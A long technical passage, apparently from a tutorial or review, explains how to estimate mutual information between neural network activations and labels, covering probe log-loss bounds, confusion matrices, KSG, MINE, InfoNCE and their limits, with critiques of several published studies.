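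Gupta and colleagues compared five calibration methods on artificial data for which they could calculate the true mutual information. They give errors as a share of the label entropy. On balanced data without noise, TabPFN, a network pretrained to classify tabular data, had an error of about 0.3% with isotonic regression. When they flipped labels at a noise level of 50%, the error rose to 21% with isotonic regression but was about 7% with Platt scaling. Overall, calibration made little difference to TabPFN on balanced data because its probabilities were already good. Calibration helped AutoGluon, a tool that searches through many kinds of model, when the data contained information about the label, but sometimes made its estimates too high when the data contained little or none.

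A lower bound shouldn't be too high on average, but the log loss formula Gupta and colleagues print could make their estimates too high. They define log loss as the entropy of the classifier's own probabilities, −Σ q·log q, which leaves out the true label. Its average equals the real log loss for a well-calibrated classifier but can be far lower for an overconfident one. With this formula, the probe that assigns 99.99% probability to its answers and is right 99% of the time would get an estimate of 0.9985 bits, and so would an equally confident probe that guesses at random. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their results show how well each classifier's confidence matched the truth, and the estimates aren't lower bounds. Anyone who copies the method can avoid this by taking the logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

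### Negative estimates and confidence intervals

Mutual information is never negative, but the bound is negative whenever the probe's loss exceeds the label entropy. The probe that assigned 99% probability to its predictions but was right 84.5% of the time is a typical case. Probes with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples often give negative bounds, because they separate the training set perfectly and learn to assign probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the representation has no information about the label, some estimates will also fall slightly below zero by chance.

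A negative estimate means that the probe predicts the labels worse than the label frequencies alone would. It doesn't show that the information is absent, and the first thing to check is the probe's calibration. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so a researcher can report "at least 0" for a single representation. For an average over many runs, it is better to keep the negative values, because raising them to zero or leaving them out inflates the average. Barber and Agakov left a few poor results with negative bounds out of one of their plots.

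A confidence interval is easy to calculate because the estimate is an average over test examples. Each example contributes the constant predictor's loss minus the probe's loss. The mean of these differences is the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of examples is its standard error. With 2,000 test examples, the probe that assigns 99% probability gets 0.919 ± 0.029 bits at the 95% level. The one that assigns 99.99% gets 0.867 ± 0.058, because each of its rare errors adds about twice the loss. If the test set contains groups of related examples, the researcher should instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The easy interval is an advantage over the neural estimators covered in a later section, which generally come without error bars, according to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025).

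The interval applies to the bound, so its upper end isn't an upper limit on the mutual information. It covers variation from drawing the test set but not from training, which only retraining on other splits or with other random seeds can show. It also fails when the probe makes no errors on the test set. If the 99.99% probe answers all 300 test examples correctly, the estimate is 0.9999 bits and the interval has zero width. But if the probe's long-run error rate were 1%, it would still answer all 300 correctly about 5% of the time, and its long-run bound would be 0.867 bits.

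### The confusion matrix and accuracy

Some probes give only answers, and some papers publish only a table of how often each true label received each predicted label. This table is the confusion matrix, and I(Y;Ŷ), the information in the probe's answers, follows from it directly. With N test examples, of which n(y,ŷ) have true label y and predicted label ŷ,

I(Y;Ŷ) = Σ (n(y,ŷ)/N) · log₂( N·n(y,ŷ) / (n(y)·n(ŷ)) )

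where n(y) and n(ŷ) are the totals for each label. The calculation is the same as for the on-off neuron in the first section, and apart from sampling error the result is a lower bound on I(Y;H).

The confusion matrix discards the probe's confidence, so the bound computed from it can be lower or higher than the bound from log loss. The table shows three probes for two balanced classes. Each probe is correct 99% of the time, with errors equally common in both classes.

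| What the probe states | Bound from log loss, bits | Confusion matrix, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Always 99.99% | 0.867 | 0.919 |
| 100% for 98% of examples (always rightly), 50% for the rest | 0.980 | 0.919 |

The confusion-matrix estimate uses only the probe's predicted labels, so overconfidence doesn't lower it, even when the probe assigns 99.99% probability to every prediction. But it also ignores any information in the probabilities about which predictions are likely to be wrong. It is easy to report alongside the log-loss bound, and a confusion-matrix estimate above that bound is a sign of poor calibration.

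An estimate computed from the confusion matrix is never negative, so when the true mutual information is zero, sampling error can only raise the estimate. For K classes and N test examples, the average excess is about (K − 1)²/(2N·ln 2) bits. This is only 0.007 bit for two classes and 100 examples, but about 0.08 bit for 76 classes, even with 50,000 examples.

If a paper reports only accuracy, two inequalities that Gupta and colleagues use give a range for the mutual information. For two balanced classes and an error rate δ, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − H₂(δ) bits, where H₂(δ) is the entropy of a δ-to-(1−δ) split. An inequality by Hellman and Raviv gives an upper bound of 1 − 2δ bits, but only if δ is the lowest error that any decoder could achieve. At 1% error, the range is 0.919 to 0.98 bits. Gupta and colleagues also tried the midpoint as an estimate and found that it overestimates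 the mutual information when classes are unbalanced. If 30% of examples belong to the rarer class and the representation contains no information, the lowest possible error is 30%, and the midpoint is 0.14 bits instead of zero.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, relate accuracy to the log-loss estimate itself. Their Theorem 2 assumes C classes, an accuracy of a, and a probe that never gives the true label a probability below ε. In bits,

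H(Y) − a·log₂C − (1−a)·log₂(1/ε) < estimate < H(Y) − (1−a)

The proof treats right and wrong answers separately. When the probe is right, the true label has the highest probability, which is above 1/C and at most 1. When it is wrong, another label has a higher probability, so the true label's probability is less than 1/2 but at least ε. Weighting these limits by a and 1 − a gives the theorem.

With two balanced classes, 99% accuracy and ε = 0.0001, the estimate could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.99 bits. Choi and colleagues call the bound quite loose and suspect that accuracy still works well in practice because real probes rarely come near the extremes.

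### When the classes are a sample

Mutual information estimates from either the confusion matrix or Fano's inequality cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. This limit does no harm for a true-or-false label, which itself carries at most one bit. It becomes a problem when the classes stand in for a larger set of possibilities, because the activations may encode more information about that set than the estimate can show.

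Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, consider brain imaging experiments in which a classifier is trained to tell from brain activity which of k pictures a person saw. The experimenter wants to know how much the activity reveals about pictures in general, but no estimate from the confusion matrix can exceed log₂ k bits, and k is an arbitrary choice. They therefore estimate the amount of information that would produce the observed error rate on average if the experimenter drew the k pictures at random from a large population.

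They prove that, when the responses have many roughly independent dimensions and the information is small relative to their number, the average error of the best classifier depends only on k and the mutual information I between picture and response. For pairs of pictures the relation works out to

average error = Φ(−√I)

with I in nats and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. An average error of 1% implies √I = 2.33, so I is 5.4 nats, or 7.8 bits, whereas the confusion matrix for two pictures can never show more than 1 bit.

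In simulations, the older estimates flattened as they approached log k. The new estimate followed the true value over most of the range but overestimated it at the top, where the approximation weakens. It also requires a near-optimal classifier, and the number of test examples it needs grows exponentially with the mutual information, because the error rate becomes too small to measure with fewer.

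The method doesn't suit most probing labels, because it assumes that the labels are random draws from an endless supply of possible labels. Zheng and Benjamini give three species of iris as an example that doesn't fit this assumption, and the labels true and false don't fit it either. The method would suit a question such as how well one can identify, from a layer's activations, which of many sentences the model was just given.

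### Layer curves in a speech model

Choi and colleagues applied the log-loss estimate to XLS-R, a speech model trained on recordings in many languages. They used its smallest version, which has 24 layers and 300 million parameters. They cut single words and phonemes (the sounds that make up words) from a dataset of 116.5 hours of speech in six languages, dropped the rare ones, and kept 76 words and 99 phonemes as labels. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over each clip and trained a probe to predict the word or phoneme.

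Choi and colleagues compared a linear probe with fine-tuning, which treats all the remaining layers of the network as part of the probe and trains them too. They call the two methods equivalent in the sense that both produce lower bounds on the same mutual information, but fine-tuning gave higher estimates throughout. On a smaller set of layers, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gave estimates between the two.

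For words, the linear probe's estimate rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The rise doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the inequality applies to I(Y;H), and the estimate at each layer is I(Y;H) minus the average KL divergence. The estimate rises if the KL divergence shrinks by more than the information does, which can happen when a layer makes the words easier to separate with a flat boundary. The high estimates from fine-tuning support this explanation, since they show that the early layers already contained word information that the linear probe missed.

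Another possible explanation is that the time-averaged vector's information about the word actually rises with depth. It could, because the average at one layer doesn't determine the average at the next, just as a single token's vector at one layer doesn't determine its vector at the next. The comparison with fine-tuning makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

The peak also depended on the task. For phonemes, the linear estimate didn't fall in the later layers. For words, the peak faded when Choi and colleagues raised the minimum number of recordings per word, which left fewer and more evenly represented words. The estimates from fine-tuning changed little as a share of the label entropy. In the early layers, fine-tuning had a higher estimate than the linear probe but slightly lower accuracy, so which probe looks better can depend on whether they are compared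 by accuracy or log loss.

The paper's second equation gives the upper limit on mutual information as the larger of the two entropies, but it should use the smaller, with min in place of max. The printed inequality is true but too weak to be useful. For a true-or-false label and a representation with 13.3 bits of entropy, it would allow up to 13.3 bits of mutual information. The paper's plots use the correct limit, H(Y), so the error doesn't affect the results.

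### Probing reasoning that isn't in words

The label can be a whole line of text instead of a class, as in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026). A language model normally reasons by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In latent chain-of-thought, the model passes vectors forward in place of some or all of the written steps, so nobody can read the reasoning directly. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of a written step, such as "600*30/100=180", the corresponding vector preserves.

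One study trained several versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on school arithmetic problems and then froze them. For each reasoning step, it saved one vector of 768 numbers. Its "unified latent probe" passes this vector through a linear map and places the result in front of the written step. Another copy of GPT-2 then predicts each token of the step from the mapped vector and the correct earlier tokens. The study trained the probe on the pooled vectors from all the models, and the probe's loss on each model's vectors is that model's score.

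The models differed in their training signal. Some learned only from the final answer, while others also learned to predict the remaining written steps as vectors gradually replaced the earlier ones. For some models, either a decoder also had to recover the written step from the vector, or the vector had to lie close to the average of the step's word vectors. To check that the ranking didn't depend on the probe, Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement with two smaller probes, whose losses per token are in the table.

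| Training signal | Extra constraint | Loss, small transformer | Loss, two-layer network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Recover the text | 0.375 | 1.310 | 34.9% (39.1% with two vectors per step) |
| Written steps | None | 0.722 | 1.755 | 31.2% |
| Answer only | Recover the text | 0.775 | 1.806 | 18.2% |
| Answer only | None | 0.824 | 1.861 | 18.3% |
| Answer only | Match the average | 1.049 | 2.145 | 13.1% |
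| Written steps | Match the average | 1.097 | 2.194 | 23.2% |

All three probes ranked the models in the same order. Chen and colleagues conclude that the information in the vectors limits how well a model reasons, and the models with the lowest losses did solve the most problems. But the model in the last row has the highest loss and still solved more problems than any model trained on answers only.

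On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, the model trained on written steps had a loss of 0.434 and solved 97.4% of the problems. The model trained only on answers had a loss of 0.546 and solved 78.6%. The text of the steps is the same for both models, and so is its entropy, which makes the bound 0.112 per token higher for the model trained on written steps. Chen and colleagues never estimate that entropy, so their losses can be used to rank the models but not to calculate how much information each one has.

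The table also shows how much the loss can depend on the probe. On the same vectors from the best model, the two probes' losses differ by 0.935 per token, more than the 0.722 between the best and worst models with the transformer probe. The description of the probe's training mentions no held-out problems either, and without them the loss could partly reflect memorized steps. Training the same decoder without the vector would supply the missing baseline by showing how well GPT-2 can predict each token of a step from the earlier ones alone. Subtracting each loss from that baseline, with both measured on new problems, would estimate the usable information per token.

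## Choosing an estimator when both variables are high-dimensional

The cross-entropy bound needs the entropy of the label, which is easy to estimate when there are only a few classes. If the second variable is also a long vector, such as an image or the activations of another network, it is no longer possible to estimate its entropy by counting how often each value occurs. The estimators in this section need only pairs (x, y) from the same example. Several of them compare these with shuffled pairs, in which each x gets the y of a different example.

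The first step is to check that the mutual information between the two variables is meaningful. If a network computes Y from X without randomness, as when X is an image and Y is a layer's activations, or when both are layers, I(X;Y) is usually infinite or equal to the entropy of the inputs, as an earlier section explained. An estimator will still return a finite number, but that number will depend mostly on the choice of estimator. Mutual information is more meaningful between two photographs of the same kind of object, between a layer and the random noise mixed into its input, or in a network that adds noise to its own activations.

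### Bins and nearest neighbours

The oldest method is binning, here applied to both variables, with each bin treated as a class. With p(a,b) for the share of pairs that fall in bin a of X and bin b of Y,

I(X;Y) ≈ Σ p(a,b) · log₂( p(a,b) / (p(a)·p(b)) )

Wide bins discard detail and lower the mutual information estimate, while narrow bins leave most cells empty and raise it, in the extreme to the full entropy of the sample. With ten bins per number, two vectors of five numbers each already have 10 billion joint cells, so no bin width works for high-dimensional activations.

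Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger avoided fixed bins in 2004 with a method known as KSG. For each of the N pairs, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y. It then counts how many examples lie closer than that in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y). In nats,

I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

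where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are strongly related, examples that are close in X are also close in Y, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high.

KSG involves no training and works well in a few dimensions. In many dimensions it underestimates mutual information, because even the nearest neighbour is far away and the counts no longer describe the local density. Each count is also at least k − 1, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). With k = 3, this limit is about 12 bits for 10,000 pairs and 6.7 bits for 256.

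### MINE and the variance problem

Neural estimators train a network called a critic, which takes a pair (x, y) and returns a score T(x,y). The critic learns to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, maximizes

average of T over true pairs − ln( average of e^T over shuffled pairs )

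The best possible critic is ln( p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ) plus any constant. The logarithm measures how much more often a pair occurs together than it would by chance, and its average over true pairs is the mutual information.

When the averages are exact, any other critic gives a lower value. If Z is the average of e^T over shuffled pairs, then q(x,y) = p(x)·p(y)·e^T/Z is a probability distribution. The mutual information exceeds the MINE formula's value by exactly KL(p‖q), which can't be negative. The argument for the cross-entropy bound has the same form.

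Estimating Z from a sample causes most of MINE's trouble. Suppose X is a random string of 20 bits and Y is a copy of it, so the mutual information is 20 bits. For the best critic (with the constant set to zero), e^T is about a million for a matching pair and zero for any other, and its average over shuffled pairs is 1. But only about one shuffled pair in a million matches, so a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no matching pairs. The estimate of Z is then zero, and the estimate of the mutual information is infinite.

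Song and Ermon showed in 2020 that the problem is general. For the best critic, e^T is the ratio r = p(x,y)/(p(x)·p(y)), which averages 1 over shuffled pairs. The average of r² over shuffled pairs equals the average of r over true pairs, and by Jensen's inequality this is at least e^I, with I in nats. So for n independent shuffled pairs,

variance of the estimate of Z ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

The variance of the estimate of Z therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information. The true value of Z is 1. With 1,000 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation of its estimate is at least 0.03 if the mutual information is 1 bit, and at least 32 if it is 20 bits. Most samples miss the rare large values, so the estimate of Z is usually too small and MINE usually overestimates the mutual information. This bias is worse when the critic has memorized its training pairs.

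Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, limits the scores to a range from −τ to τ, but only in the second term:

average of T over true pairs − ln( average of e^clip(T, −τ, τ) over shuffled pairs )

Clipping stops a single shuffled pair from dominating the average. However, once the critic's scores pass τ, they can rise further for true pairs without any added penalty from the shuffled ones. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* gives the formula as a lower bound, but clipping removes that guarantee, and the paper's experiments show that SMILE can overestimate. With τ = 5 nats (7.2 bits), SMILE was accurate when the true value was 4 bits, but when the true value was 8 bits, its estimate rose far above that as the dataset grew.

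### Why InfoNCE stops at the log of the batch size

InfoNCE, introduced by van den Oord and colleagues in 2018, is more stable. It takes a batch of B true pairs and computes

average over i of log₂( e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / [ (1/B) · Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ] )

The critic is given xᵢ and has to pick out yᵢ from all B candidates. The sum in the denominator includes the term for the right answer, j = i, and every other term is positive, so the sum is greater than e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ). The fraction is therefore less than B, and its logarithm is less than log₂ B. This holds for every example, so the average is also less than log₂ B.

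A batch of 128 pairs can't yield an estimate above 7 bits, whatever the data. Each further bit requires doubling the batch, so an estimate of 20 bits would take about a million pairs.

InfoNCE can also be read as a cross-entropy bound. The label is the position of the right answer in a batch of size B, which has an entropy of log₂ B, and InfoNCE is that entropy minus the critic's log loss. This label replaces a variable of unknown entropy, and the estimate can't exceed the label's entropy, which the researcher sets by choosing the batch size.

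This ceiling comes from the estimator. If 10,000 images each produce a different vector at two layers of a frozen network, the layers share at least 13.3 bits about which image the network received. With a good critic and a batch of 128, the estimate would be almost 7 bits for this pair of layers and for any other pair, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the network preserves a constant amount of information with depth.

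Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, tested estimators on two sets of artificial image pairs with known mutual information. When the true value was 3, InfoNCE returned 2.63 on one set and 2.49 on the other. When it was 7, InfoNCE returned 3.83 and 3.86, and MINE returned 5.46 and 5.39. InfoNCE's estimates at a true value of 7 were nearly the same for two different kinds of image, as one would expect if the estimator had reached a ceiling.

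### What no method can guarantee

The exponential cost isn't a quirk of InfoNCE. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that it applies to any method that promises a lower bound without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number that, for every possible distribution, is no larger than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for N of at least 50, and whatever the distribution, the number is at most

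2·ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would require some 90 trillion samples.

For discrete variables, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. The proof takes a distribution with a vast number of possible outcomes and constructs a decoy for it. The decoy keeps the kN² most common outcomes, for some constant k, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN². It has at most 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), which is 2·ln N plus a constant.

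In N draws, almost none of the rare outcomes will appear twice, for the same reason that people in a small group rarely share a birthday. Both distributions therefore produce the same pattern of repeats, and a method that must be correct for the decoy can't give a higher estimate for the original. McAllester and Stratos extend the result to continuous variables by binning them. They also found an error in the original MINE paper's claim that the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially.

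The theorem leaves several options open.

- A method can make assumptions about the distribution. If a researcher generated Y herself as random strings of 100 bits, she knows its entropy and has ruled out the decoy. The cross-entropy bound can then certify close to 100 bits from an ordinary test set.
- A method can give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second log loss from the first. The difference can err in either direction, but it has no ceiling at the log of the sample size.
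- Small amounts of information remain measurable, because the limit is far above them.

Most probing falls under the last of these. A true-or-false label has at most 1 bit of information, which is well below the limits of 7 bits for a batch of 128 and 18.5 bits under the theorem, even with 50 samples. When a two-class estimate flattens just below 1 bit, the cause is usually the entropy of the label and almost never an estimator ceiling.

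InfoNCE slightly underestimates mutual information with balanced binary labels when the batch is large, and more so when it is small. About half of the wrong answers in a batch have the same label as the right one, so the critic can't distinguish them from it. If the representation separates the two classes perfectly, the true value is 1 bit, but InfoNCE would average 0.5 bit with a batch of 2 and 0.994 bit with a batch of 128. The shortfall at 128 is tiny, but it matters near the top of the scale, and an ordinary probe doesn't have it.

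### Latent dimension matters more than vector length

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman argue that the sample size needed depends on the latent dimension, the number of underlying variables through which X and Y are related, rather than on the length of the vectors. Estimates for activation vectors with thousands of dimensions may therefore not need an enormous sample.

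The main test starts from ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with 4 bits of mutual information in total. A random, frozen network turns the ten X variables into 500 numbers, and a different one does the same for Y. The critic uses a separate small network to compress each 500-number vector to a short embedding, and its score is the dot product of the two embeddings.

They then kept the vectors at 500 numbers and the mutual information at 4 bits, but varied the latent dimension. With ten latent dimensions, InfoNCE approached 4 bits with fewer than 500 samples, as long as the embeddings had at least ten dimensions. With 100 latent dimensions, it recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples. With 500, it stayed far below 4 bits at every sample size. Spreading the same 4 bits over more dimensions leaves less in each, 0.4 bit with ten dimensions but only 0.008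 with 500, and the critic can't distinguish such weak relationships from chance.

A calculation for Gaussian variables supports this. The number of samples needed to detect any mutual information is roughly the square of the latent dimension divided by the mutual information. The exact formula gives about 550 samples for 100 latent dimensions and 18,000 for 500. Estimating the mutual information accurately takes more samples than detecting it.

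### Checking an estimate without knowing the truth

With a limited dataset, the critic eventually memorizes its training pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the estimate on training data keeps rising, with no visible change as it passes the true value, while the estimate on held-out data rises, peaks and collapses. Their rule is to report the *training* estimate from the epoch at which the held-out estimate peaks.

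This is unusual, since researchers normally report test results. The paper argues that the held-out estimate is too low on average, and its experiments confirm this. However, the reported number is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information. The justification also assumes that the critic is already close to the best possible one, and the paper describes its proof as loose.

The rest of the procedure checks whether the estimate depends on the size of the sample or of the critic.

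1. Start with InfoNCE. If it levels off near the log of the batch size, enlarge the batch or switch to SMILE, preferably with the added regularization described below.
2. Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and estimate the mutual information in each part.
3. Repeat with longer embeddings until the estimate stops rising.
4. Plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which stands for unlimited data, and report that value with its error range.
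5. If the points curve, drop the smallest parts and try again. If a straight line fits only up to about γ = 5, report that the estimate is unreliable.

The regularized version of SMILE adds noise to the embeddings and penalizes excess information in them. When the true mutual information was 8 bits, this version was accurate, while plain SMILE overestimated it and InfoNCE leveled off near 7 bits.

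The table compares the InfoNCE procedure with other estimators on the ten-dimensional problem, where the true mutual information is 4 bits. Latent MI compresses X and Y separately before applying KSG. GAN-DIME trains a critic with one formula and computes the estimate with another. MINDE uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data.

| Estimator | 256 pairs, bits | 16,384 pairs, bits |
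|---|---|---|
| KSG | 1 to 2.8, depending on k and sample size | 1 to 2.8, depending on k and sample size |
| Latent MI | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.05 |
| MINDE (conditional version) | Failed | 131 |
| InfoNCE with the checks | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |

The estimate of 4.1 bits in the last row, from 256 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors, is remarkable but may be partly due to luck. With 64 times as much data, the estimate is further from the true value, which falls outside its error range. When γ is 10, each part has about 25 pairs, so InfoNCE can't exceed 4.6 bits there, which isn't far above the true value.

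Czyż and colleagues published a broader test in 2023, a benchmark of 40 artificial problems with vectors of up to 50 dimensions. They started from distributions with known mutual information and distorted many of them with invertible maps, which leave the mutual information unchanged. Abdelaleem and colleagues' procedure matched or improved on plain InfoNCE on most of the problems. For two 50-dimensional Gaussian vectors with 1.62 nats of mutual information, plain InfoNCE gave 1.4 and their procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03.

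On the same benchmark, the straight-line check passed an inaccurate estimate and flagged an accurate one. For a three-dimensional problem with a spiral distortion, the true value was 1.02 nats, but the procedure with a small critic returned 0.69 ± 0.04. According to the paper, the check flagged the small critic as inadequate on the spirals, but in the paper's own results this estimate passed. A larger critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. On the five-dimensional spiral, the larger critic's estimate of 1.04 ± 0.08 was close to the true value, but the check marked it as unreliable.

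Splitting the data shows whether the estimate would change with more samples, but a critic that is too simple can be wrong by the same amount at every sample size. Anyone who follows the procedure should therefore also try a larger critic, even if the line is straight.

### Images and a frozen backbone

The CIFAR experiments come closest to probing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively, with 3,072 numbers per photograph. Abdelaleem and colleagues made each pair by taking two different photographs of the same class and altering each at random. The two images have only their class in common, so their mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the class, which is 3.3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 6.6 bits for CIFAR-100.

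Training the whole critic from scratch gave estimates that kept rising with the number of samples and hadn't levelled off by about 100,000. When the critic instead used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-20 (a small image classifier) as its backbone, and only its last part was trained on the ResNet's activations, the estimates settled quickly and hardly changed with sample size, at about 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100.

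The critic needs far fewer samples for activations because the network has already compressed the images.

Abdelaleem and colleagues treat the plateau at 4 bits as an empirical upper limit on the information that the two images share, and explain the gap to 6.6 bits by the similarity of the classes. But by the data-processing inequality, the activations of the two images can't share more information than the images do. The plateau therefore shows how much the critic could get from ResNet-20's activations. A better classifier might retain more, in which case the figure for the images would be higher. The estimates from critics trained from scratch approach the same values, which gives some support to their reading, though those critics had the same architecture.

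Another test of the procedure used a noisy version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it's safer to assume that the classes are distinct. With 16,384 pairs, the procedure estimated the mutual information at 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.

### Estimators that assume more

Since no method can guarantee a high value without assumptions, some newer estimators make assumptions on purpose.

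The vector copula estimator of Chen and colleagues models each variable's distribution separately from the dependence between the two. A separate model for each variable learns an invertible map that spreads its values evenly over a cube. The joint density of the transformed pair, c, then equals p(x,y)/(p(x)·p(y)), so the mutual information is the average of log c over true pairs. The estimator assumes that c is a mixture of 1 to 32 simple Gaussian shapes and chooses the number using held-out data.

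On one of the two image sets, where the true value was 7, the copula estimator returned 6.53, closer than any other estimator in the comparison. On the other set it returned 5.02, a lower estimate than MINE's, probably because the relationship was too complicated for the mixture. Chen and colleagues also tested pairs of film reviews, converted to vectors by a language model. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and a true value of about 2.1, the copula estimator gave 2.01, MINE 1.83 and InfoNCE 1.64. For BERT, with a true value of about 1.5, the copula estimator gave 1.22 and the other two about 1.4. Both experiments first compressed the data to 16 dimensions, so the results don't show how the estimator would handle a raw activation vector.

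*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict mutual information directly from samples, using 625,000 artificial datasets for which the true value was known. The datasets had 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. On test sets with 300 to 500 samples, the mean squared errors were as follows:

| Estimator | Kinds of distribution in MIST's training | New kinds of distribution |
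|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 |
| Vector copulas | 16 | 24 |
| KSG | 27 | 43 |
| InfoNCE | 32 | 50 |
| MINE | 120,000 | 33,000 |

Some of these errors occur because an estimator has a maximum value it can return. InfoNCE can't exceed 6.2 nats with 500 samples, while the true values go up to 40. MIST can return any value because it relies on what it learned about typical distributions, a kind of assumption that the theorem of McAllester and Stratos permits.

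MIST is much less reliable on new kinds of distribution than on familiar ones. Its squared error of 8.8 on new kinds corresponds to a typical error of about 3. Its accuracy drops further if the new distribution also has more dimensions than the data MIST was trained on, as almost any layer of a language model would.

Gritsai and colleagues also ran MIST through three consistency tests that Song and Ermon proposed. An estimate of mutual information should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when part of the data is discarded, and should double for two independent copies of the same problem. MIST roughly passed the first test and failed the other two. The second test matters most for comparing layers, because an estimator that fails it can rank two layers in the wrong order.

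### MINE on diffusion transformers

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied these estimators to diffusion models in *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Many current ones use a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Researchers have found that the activations of these diffusion transformers are often less useful for other tasks than those of older designs. The team suspected the cause was a lack of long skip connections, which carry activations directly from an early layer to a late one.

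Their explanation is that the last layers need information about both the clean image and the noise in the input. Without a shortcut, the noise has to pass through the middle layers, where it takes up capacity those layers could use to represent the image.

One study trained two diffusion transformers from scratch on ImageNet, one with long skip connections and one without. At each layer, it used MINE to estimate the mutual information between the activations and a compressed form of the clean image, and between the activations and the added noise. In the middle layers, the network with skip connections had higher estimates for the image and lower estimates for the noise, as predicted.

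MINE can be sensitive to its settings, so Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with two critics, one with 512 hidden channels trained for 600 steps and the other with 1,024 hidden channels trained for 1,000 steps. They ran each with three random seeds and extracted the activations again every time. All the runs led to the same conclusion.

The repeated runs make it unlikely that the pattern comes from an unlucky seed or one particular critic, so they are a useful check for problems with MINE's variance. But the runs had a lot in common, and repeating them can't reveal an error they share.

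- Before each estimate, they averaged the activations over all positions in the image. Noise that differs from one position to the next largely cancels out in such an average, so the estimates describe the averaged vector and could miss much of what the layer contains.
- Both critics trained for a short time. A network that makes the noise harder to read off would get a lower estimate even if the noise were still fully recoverable. Under that reading, the result concerns usable information.
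- The seeds varied the measurement but not the two diffusion models. A difference between two individual networks could persist through any number of critics.

The conclusion may still be right. Meng and colleagues call the estimates correlational evidence and add other experiments. The network with skip connections scored 41.1 on a test of matching corresponding points between images, while the network without them scored 34.7. The network with skip connections still scored 38.9 when they stopped its training early, at a point where the two networks generated images of similar quality.

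The ranking of the two networks is therefore more trustworthy than any particular estimate in bits. A researcher could check the ranking by running the same critics on artificial vectors of the same size with a known amount of shared information, and by repeating the comparison with InfoNCE. InfoNCE tends to underestimate mutual information where MINE tends to overestimate it, so if the two agreed, a shared error would be a less likely explanation.

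## Why the measure flattens when classes are nearly separable

Even a perfect estimator would return almost the same value for a layer that separates two classes well and for one that separates them far better. Once the activations nearly determine the label, little uncertainty about the label remains to be removed. The estimate therefore saturates, staying almost constant while the separation it should track keeps changing. This flattening is a property of mutual information itself, whereas the InfoNCE ceiling at the log of the batch size is a limit of the estimator.

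### Mutual information as a measure of overlap

Suppose half of a set of statements are true. Write p₁(h) for the probability density of the activation vector h among true statements, p₀(h) for its density among false ones, and m(h) = ½p₁(h) + ½p₀(h) for its density among all statements. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a vector's density within its own class divided by its density overall, so

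I(Y;H) = ½·KL(p₁‖m) + ½·KL(p₀‖m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two classes. It is 0 if true and false statements have the same distribution of activations and 1 bit if their distributions don't overlap at all.

It can't exceed 1 bit because m already contains half of each class. The density p₁(h) is therefore never more than twice m(h), and log₂ 2 is 1. A direct comparison of the classes, KL(p₁‖p₀), has no such limit. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are 2 standard deviations apart, it is 2.9 bits, and at 10 standard deviations it is 72 bits. (With unequal classes the two terms have the class frequencies as weights, and the limit is H(Y).)

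1 − I(Y;H) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known. All of it comes from vectors that both true and false statements can produce. A vector that only true statements produce leaves no uncertainty, whatever its distance from the vectors for false statements. Moving two distant classes further apart therefore changes I(Y;H) only by reducing the small overlap that remains.

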